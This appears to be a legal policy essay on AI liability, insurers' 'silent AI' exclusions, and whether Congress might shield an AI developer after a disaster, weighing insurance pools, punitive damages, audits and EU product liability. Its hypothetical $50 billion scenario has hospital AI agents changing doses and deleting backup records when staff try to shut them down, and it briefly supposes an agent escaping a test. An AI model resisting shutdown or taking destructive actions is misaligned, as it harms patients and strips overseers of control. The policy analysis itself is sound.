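Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they cover losses from it by default. Lawyers call this *silent AI*. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) compares the situation to one about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then excluded hacking from those policies and built a separate market in cyber insurance.

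In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for harm from a company's products or finished work. Lyons notes that the broadest exclusion defines generative AI as any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including computer code. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use the exclusions, though nobody yet knew how widely they would apply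 them.

Insurers worry most about one fault causing many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective items before anyone noticed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so a fault at one of them could cause claims on a larger scale. The paper recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at those companies for now, which would leave businesses uninsured against the kind of disaster most likely to produce a plea for immunity.

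Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026 that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, and that no single insurer may be able to cover a catastrophic one (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has given indemnities with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

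Insurers' retreat from AI risks resembles the swine flu programme, which insurers also left because they could not price the risk, not because they had paid large claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But the vaccine makers would not supply without cover, whereas AI developers have kept selling. Some British insurers are also writing explicit AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

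Congress could respond to insurers' retreat from AI by building up an AI insurance market instead of granting immunity. Allen (2026) proposes policies for doing so in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A developer's own warnings could also be used against a claim that it did not foresee a disaster. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A plaintiff who had to prove that Anthropic could foresee a disaster would surely quote it.

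### Reasons to doubt a rescue

The government can replace a single developer fairly quickly. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said by mid-June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". The Pentagon had an interest in making the change sound easy, but even a slower move would weaken the claim that the country could not do without a single company.

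A strategically important firm can also lose the government's favour. In February Trump said the government did not need or want Anthropic's technology, and in March government lawyers called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. If Anthropic had caused a disaster that spring, the administration would probably not have asked Congress to protect it.

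Competition is a weaker safeguard if the whole industry needs help. The United States had many airlines in 2001, and Congress protected all of them because the attacks had frightened insurers across the industry. If an AI disaster led insurers to drop every large developer, the Pentagon could not avoid the problem by switching to a competitor.

Claims against AI developers have not been ruinous so far. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), so its copyright settlement cost less than 0.2 percent of that value. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI backed away from the safe harbour in Illinois. Both are better evidence that voters are hostile to AI than the article's headline, which is thin evidence. Florida's Republican government has asked a court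 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

However, Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. So far, opposition to AI companies has defeated some of the companies' requests but has not produced a binding federal safety law.

The cause of the disaster would probably matter too. Many people saw the airlines as victims of the September 11 attacks. A developer might get similar sympathy if foreign spies stole its model and used it to attack a power grid, but much less if its own agent escaped during a test that employees had called unsafe.

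Developers have also undermined the argument that any delay would be disastrous. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed a new model (Eastland 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*). But postponing a model that nobody uses yet is much less disruptive than withdrawing one that hospitals rely on.

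### A $50 billion disaster

Suppose that in March 2028 a developer releases an update to its model without running a test its engineers recommended. Hospitals in the United States and Europe use agents built on the model to manage prescriptions. The agents change doses and delete the backup records when staff try to shut them down. Other agents stop payments at thousands of American companies. The Pentagon uses the same model to plan supplies and analyse intelligence.

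The harm consists of $15 billion for American deaths and injuries, $30 billion in American business losses and $5 billion for injuries in Europe. Contracts and ordinary injury law would probably defeat many of the business claims. If they defeat $20 billion of those claims, the developer owes $30 billion. It has $2 billion of insurance and $40 billion in cash, so it could pay, but its share price would collapse.

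Congress could give the developer the most complete protection. Members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027 want heavier regulation of AI, while the administration prefers a light touch and could veto their bills, according to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. A bill to cancel the claims would also need support from both Congress and the administration. Hospitals and businesses that had lost money would oppose it, as would their insurers, which usually acquire the right to sue whoever caused a loss they have paid for. These opponents are much richer than the parents in the thimerosal cases.

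Congress might more easily copy the airline law of 2001. It could limit the developer's liability to its insurance coverage, pay injured people from a public fund, and attach both measures to a spending bill within weeks. The hospitals would probably ask for a cap too, as the owners of the World Trade Center did. Congress could also wait, since the first trial might not start until 2031 and a clause ending the pending suits would attract less attention by then.

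| Outcome ($ billion) | Developer and its insurers | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts decide all the claims | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Immunity from American claims | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| American liability capped at the insurance, with a fund for deaths and injuries | 7 | 15 | 28 |
| Government replaces the developer in American suits and waives its own defences | 5 | 25 | 20 |

The figures assume that European claims survive whatever Congress does. A developer that expected the cap and fund would expect to pay less than a quarter of what it owed. In the model of safety spending, that weakens the incentive to spend on safety about as much as a three-in-four chance of full immunity, even though victims would do much better than under immunity.

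The President could act faster than Congress but with less effect. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects conduct that results from complying with an order, so an order signed after the disaster would not excuse a test the developer had already skipped. Under Public Law 85-804, the Pentagon could amend its contracts to pay the developer more, but the victims' claims would remain. The President could also pardon people accused of federal crimes and tell the Justice Department not to seek penalties, but neither step would stop private lawsuits.

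The state secrets privilege would be the administration's strongest tool. The Justice Department could argue that explaining why the model failed would teach hostile states how to attack the military's copy. If the judge agreed, victims might be unable to prove that the developer had been careless, and they would then get nothing, even though Congress had not voted to grant immunity.

The courts would probably reject the government contractor defence, because no official had specified the design of the hospital version. Preemption would be a bigger danger if Congress had created a federal licence for frontier models by 2028. The developer would cite *Durnell* and argue that a jury could not demand a test that the licensing agency had not required. The success of that argument would depend on the wording of the licensing law.

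If the developer could not pay, a bankruptcy court could let it keep running the model for the army and hospitals while the court dealt with the claims. Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and stayed in business, and a trust for its victims came to own most of its shares. A similar arrangement would keep the model available without protecting the developer's shareholders, which makes it the best answer to the argument that the national interest requires immunity.

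Blanket immunity looks unlikely in this scenario because so many of the victims would have political influence. A liability cap with a public fund is much more plausible, and a partial shield through secrecy or preemption is plausible even if Congress does nothing.

### Two tests for a remedy

A remedy for this problem should leave the developer better off for having been careful, and it should be hard for a later government to cancel.

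| Remedy | Does being careful still pay? | Who could undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | If premiums follow risk | Congress, by cancelling the insured claims |
| Pool paid in advance | If contributions follow risk | Congress, but it would have to return the money |
| Government indemnity with risk-based fees | If fees follow risk | Congress, or officials who set fees too low |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes | Nobody, once a judgment is final |
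| Immunity in return for audits and disclosure | Yes, for precautions the auditors check | Congress, by excusing a firm that failed |
| Government as defendant | Only if it recovers the money | Officials who choose not to recover it |
| State enforcement | Yes | Congress, by preemption |
| European courts | Yes, for harm in Europe | No American institution directly |
| Direct regulation | While officials enforce it | The President, by not enforcing it, or Congress |

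### Insurance and pools paid in advance

Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, and nobody would have to prove it was careless. The law would cap its total liability, and Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

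Trout argues for mandatory insurance partly because of the *winner's curse*. The developer that moves fastest is likely to be one that underestimates the danger, so it is also likely to buy too little insurance voluntarily. Under a mandate, it would pay a premium every year for a risk it would otherwise ignore.

Insurers in other industries often do little to improve safety, because competitors can copy their research and customers can leave a strict insurer for a lenient one. Trout argues that insurers would not compete over AI catastrophes, because they would have to pool their money to cover them, as they did for nuclear power, and that customers could not leave because the law would require coverage.

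Lack of money is a harder problem. Trout and colleagues think AI insurance policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but such a policy would cover only a small part of a $50 billion loss. An insurer that expects Congress to cancel the claims also has less reason to charge a careless developer more.

If developers expect immunity, a pool they pay into before any disaster would work better. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year, the pool would hold $50 billion after ten years, before interest. Each would pay less per year than Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. Cancelling the victims' claims would save the developers nothing unless Congress also refunded their payments, which would be much harder to defend in public than ending lawsuits.

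A pool would hold only $10 billion if a disaster happened in its second year. If every developer paid the same amount, as with the nuclear levy, none would save money by being more careful, so contributions would have to depend on audits or safety records.

Trout and colleagues suggest adding other sources of money, including a mutual insurer owned by the developers, a government backstop, and catastrophe bonds. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If the payout depends on the disaster itself rather than a court's finding of liability, the chance of immunity does not affect the bond's price. A developer that expected immunity would have little reason to issue such a bond, so the law would have to require it.

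The 2026 report also gives governments a reason to act before a disaster. It estimates that a catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and caused a slowdown, as they did with terrorism insurance in 2001. Trout and three of the co-authors work for a company that insures AI, so they would benefit from the market they recommend.

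### A government indemnity with risk-based fees

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout argues that a government is already the insurer of last resort because it can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, and that it should charge for this. Developers would have to join a government insurance scheme if they trained models above a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for how efficiently they used it, and would pay a fee for each training run.

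The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Suppose the survey asks whether models of a certain size have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster within a year. Each expert answers yes or no and predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. If 30 percent say yes and the typical prediction was 20 percent, yes is more common than predicted, and everyone who chose it earns a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus, provided that most other experts are honest.

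Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, so Trout would ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, fine developers that collude, and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Developers could still exaggerate the dangers to raise their rivals' fees, so the method depends heavily on the independent experts. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

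The government would spend the fees on safety research, matching developers' contributions with a formula that favours projects with many supporters. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave $4 million alone.

The indemnity scheme gives developers a financial reason to be careful if the fees are set correctly, because developers pay them before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, a developer sure of a rescue would have almost no such reason. Officials who want to help domestic companies might freeze the fees, and a later Congress could repeal them but keep the indemnity.

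Publishing the survey results would make such a discount visible. Trout also wants the scheme to expire unless Congress renews it, or to shift more responsibility to developers over time, as the nuclear scheme did. Even if the fee were set perfectly, the government could not compensate anyone for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, one of the professors who criticised the Illinois safe harbour, proposed another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a developer causes a small harm in a way that could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. Suppose a runaway AI agent does $20 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same failure had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The court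 could award $20 million in compensation and a further $50 million in punitive damages, which is one-thousandth of $50 billion.

The prospect of immunity would weaken this remedy less than most, because the developer would pay for some of its catastrophic risk before a catastrophe gave the government a reason to intervene. A $70 million judgment would not threaten a large developer's survival, so the developer could hardly ask Congress for help on the ground that the country might lose its supplier. Once the judgment was final, Congress could not reopen it.

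Trout doubts that using punitive damages this way would work. Courts have never done so, and the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be valid. The award in the example above is two and a half times the compensation, well within that limit. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 100, the punitive award would be $500 million, or 25 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the misconduct could have done far more harm.

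Trout also objects that small harms may not resemble the catastrophes they are supposed to represent, and that jurors would guess at the probabilities. Developers might then spend more on lawyers than on safety. These are serious problems, though Trout's survey could reduce the guesswork if courts accepted its estimates as evidence. Nobody would have a claim after a near miss that caused no injury. Anthropic's unprocessed visa applications, for example, injured nobody who could sue.

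### Protection in return for audits and disclosure

A company that is sure of immunity only if it takes proper precautions has a strong incentive to take them. Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers document their safety work in detail, that a federal body certify it, and that a liability cap encourage developers to take part. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said such thorough records could substantially reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. This suggests that developers would benefit from good records even without a new cap.

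The danger is that developers will write documents instead of making their systems safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima combined formal compliance with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. The Illinois safe harbour would have required only that developers publish documents and not act recklessly.

A stronger version would offer narrower protection and verify developers' conduct more closely. For instance, a developer that passed an independent audit could be exempt from punitive damages but would still have to compensate victims, and it would lose the exemption if it had hidden a known risk. California took a step in this direction in September 2026, when it set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

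Congress could still grant immunity to a developer that had failed its audit. A written warning from an auditor would make that harder to justify, because the Senate committee defended immunity for the telephone companies mainly on the grounds that they had acted in good faith.

### The government as defendant

If the government replaces the developer as defendant and waives its own defences, as Senators Specter and Whitehouse proposed, victims can recover as much as before. The developer's incentive to prevent harm depends on whether the government then makes the developer repay it, as the swine flu law allowed.

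Officials may not want to bring recovery suits against a company that supplies the army. Congress could let private people bring them on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. The Justice Department can ask a judge to dismiss suits under that act, so a new law would need to limit this power. Even then, a later Congress could cancel a debt owed to the government more easily than one owed to victims, because no victim would lose money.

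### State enforcement

State officials can act when federal officials prefer not to. Florida is suing OpenAI, and a California law signed in September requires companion chatbot operators to have parental controls and outside child safety audits. A state can also sue for its own losses, as New Hampshire did over MTBE, which gives its senators a reason to defend the claim.

Developers complain that state laws conflict, but this is a better argument against detailed state rules than against lawsuits over actual injuries, because a company can pay damages in several states without building a separate model for each.

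Congress can override state law and block claims by public bodies, as it did when it ended cities' suits against gun makers. State enforcement therefore offers little protection against immunity if Congress is determined to help a developer. It offers more if a President acts alone, because the President can't drop a state's lawsuit.

### European courts

Victims in Europe can sue under laws that no American institution controls. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

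The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of personal data. It has no overall cap on liability, whereas the 1985 directive allowed countries to set one. If a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

A European judge can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. If the US Justice Department forbade a developer to explain in court why its model had failed, the judge might hold that silence against the developer.

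The directive does not cover businesses' claims or people hurt outside Europe. In many countries, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and an AI developer would probably try this defence. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU also planned a directive to make negligence claims easier but abandoned it in early 2025.

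Congress could stop American courts from enforcing European judgments, as it did in 2010 for foreign defamation judgments that conflict with American speech protections. But it could not protect the developer's bank accounts, offices or customer income in Europe. European governments could cancel the claims only if they met the strict test of the European Convention on Human Rights or compensated the victims themselves.

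The United States could apply political pressure instead, as the Trump administration has done by threatening tariffs over European technology rules. A developer might delay releasing its models in Europe to avoid the risk of claims there. In the $50 billion scenario, European claims would cost the developer at most $5 billion, which is too little to make it take the efficient level of care but still substantial.

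### Regulation that does not depend on lawsuits

A regulator can demand precautions before an accident, when the government does not yet have to choose between the victims and a supplier it needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Eastland reports that Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt any model that is too powerful to contain easily. Amodei also proposed a 60- to 90-day ban on using a company's latest models to train their successors.

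These measures would do more than liability to prevent a disaster that no company could pay for. Evaluators inside a company would also see problems that a court might discover only years later, if ever. But a regulator may misjudge the risk, and a developer with enough influence to win immunity might also win lenient rules.

Regulation is also the easiest remedy to suspend. The President stopped enforcing the TikTok law without a vote in Congress, and an administration could do the same with an AI safety law. The September accord is even weaker because it is voluntary. Congress could reduce the risk that federal rules go unenforced by letting states or injured people enforce them too.

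A federal safety law could also unintentionally weaken injury suits if courts decided that federal approval displaced state claims. Congress avoided this in the boat safety law at issue in *Sprietsma* by providing that a manufacturer that meets federal standards can still be liable under state injury law. The Supreme Court relied on that provision when it let the suit proceed. If an AI law included the same provision, a developer could not use federal approval to defeat its victims' claims unless it persuaded a later Congress to remove the provision and clearly apply the change to pending suits.
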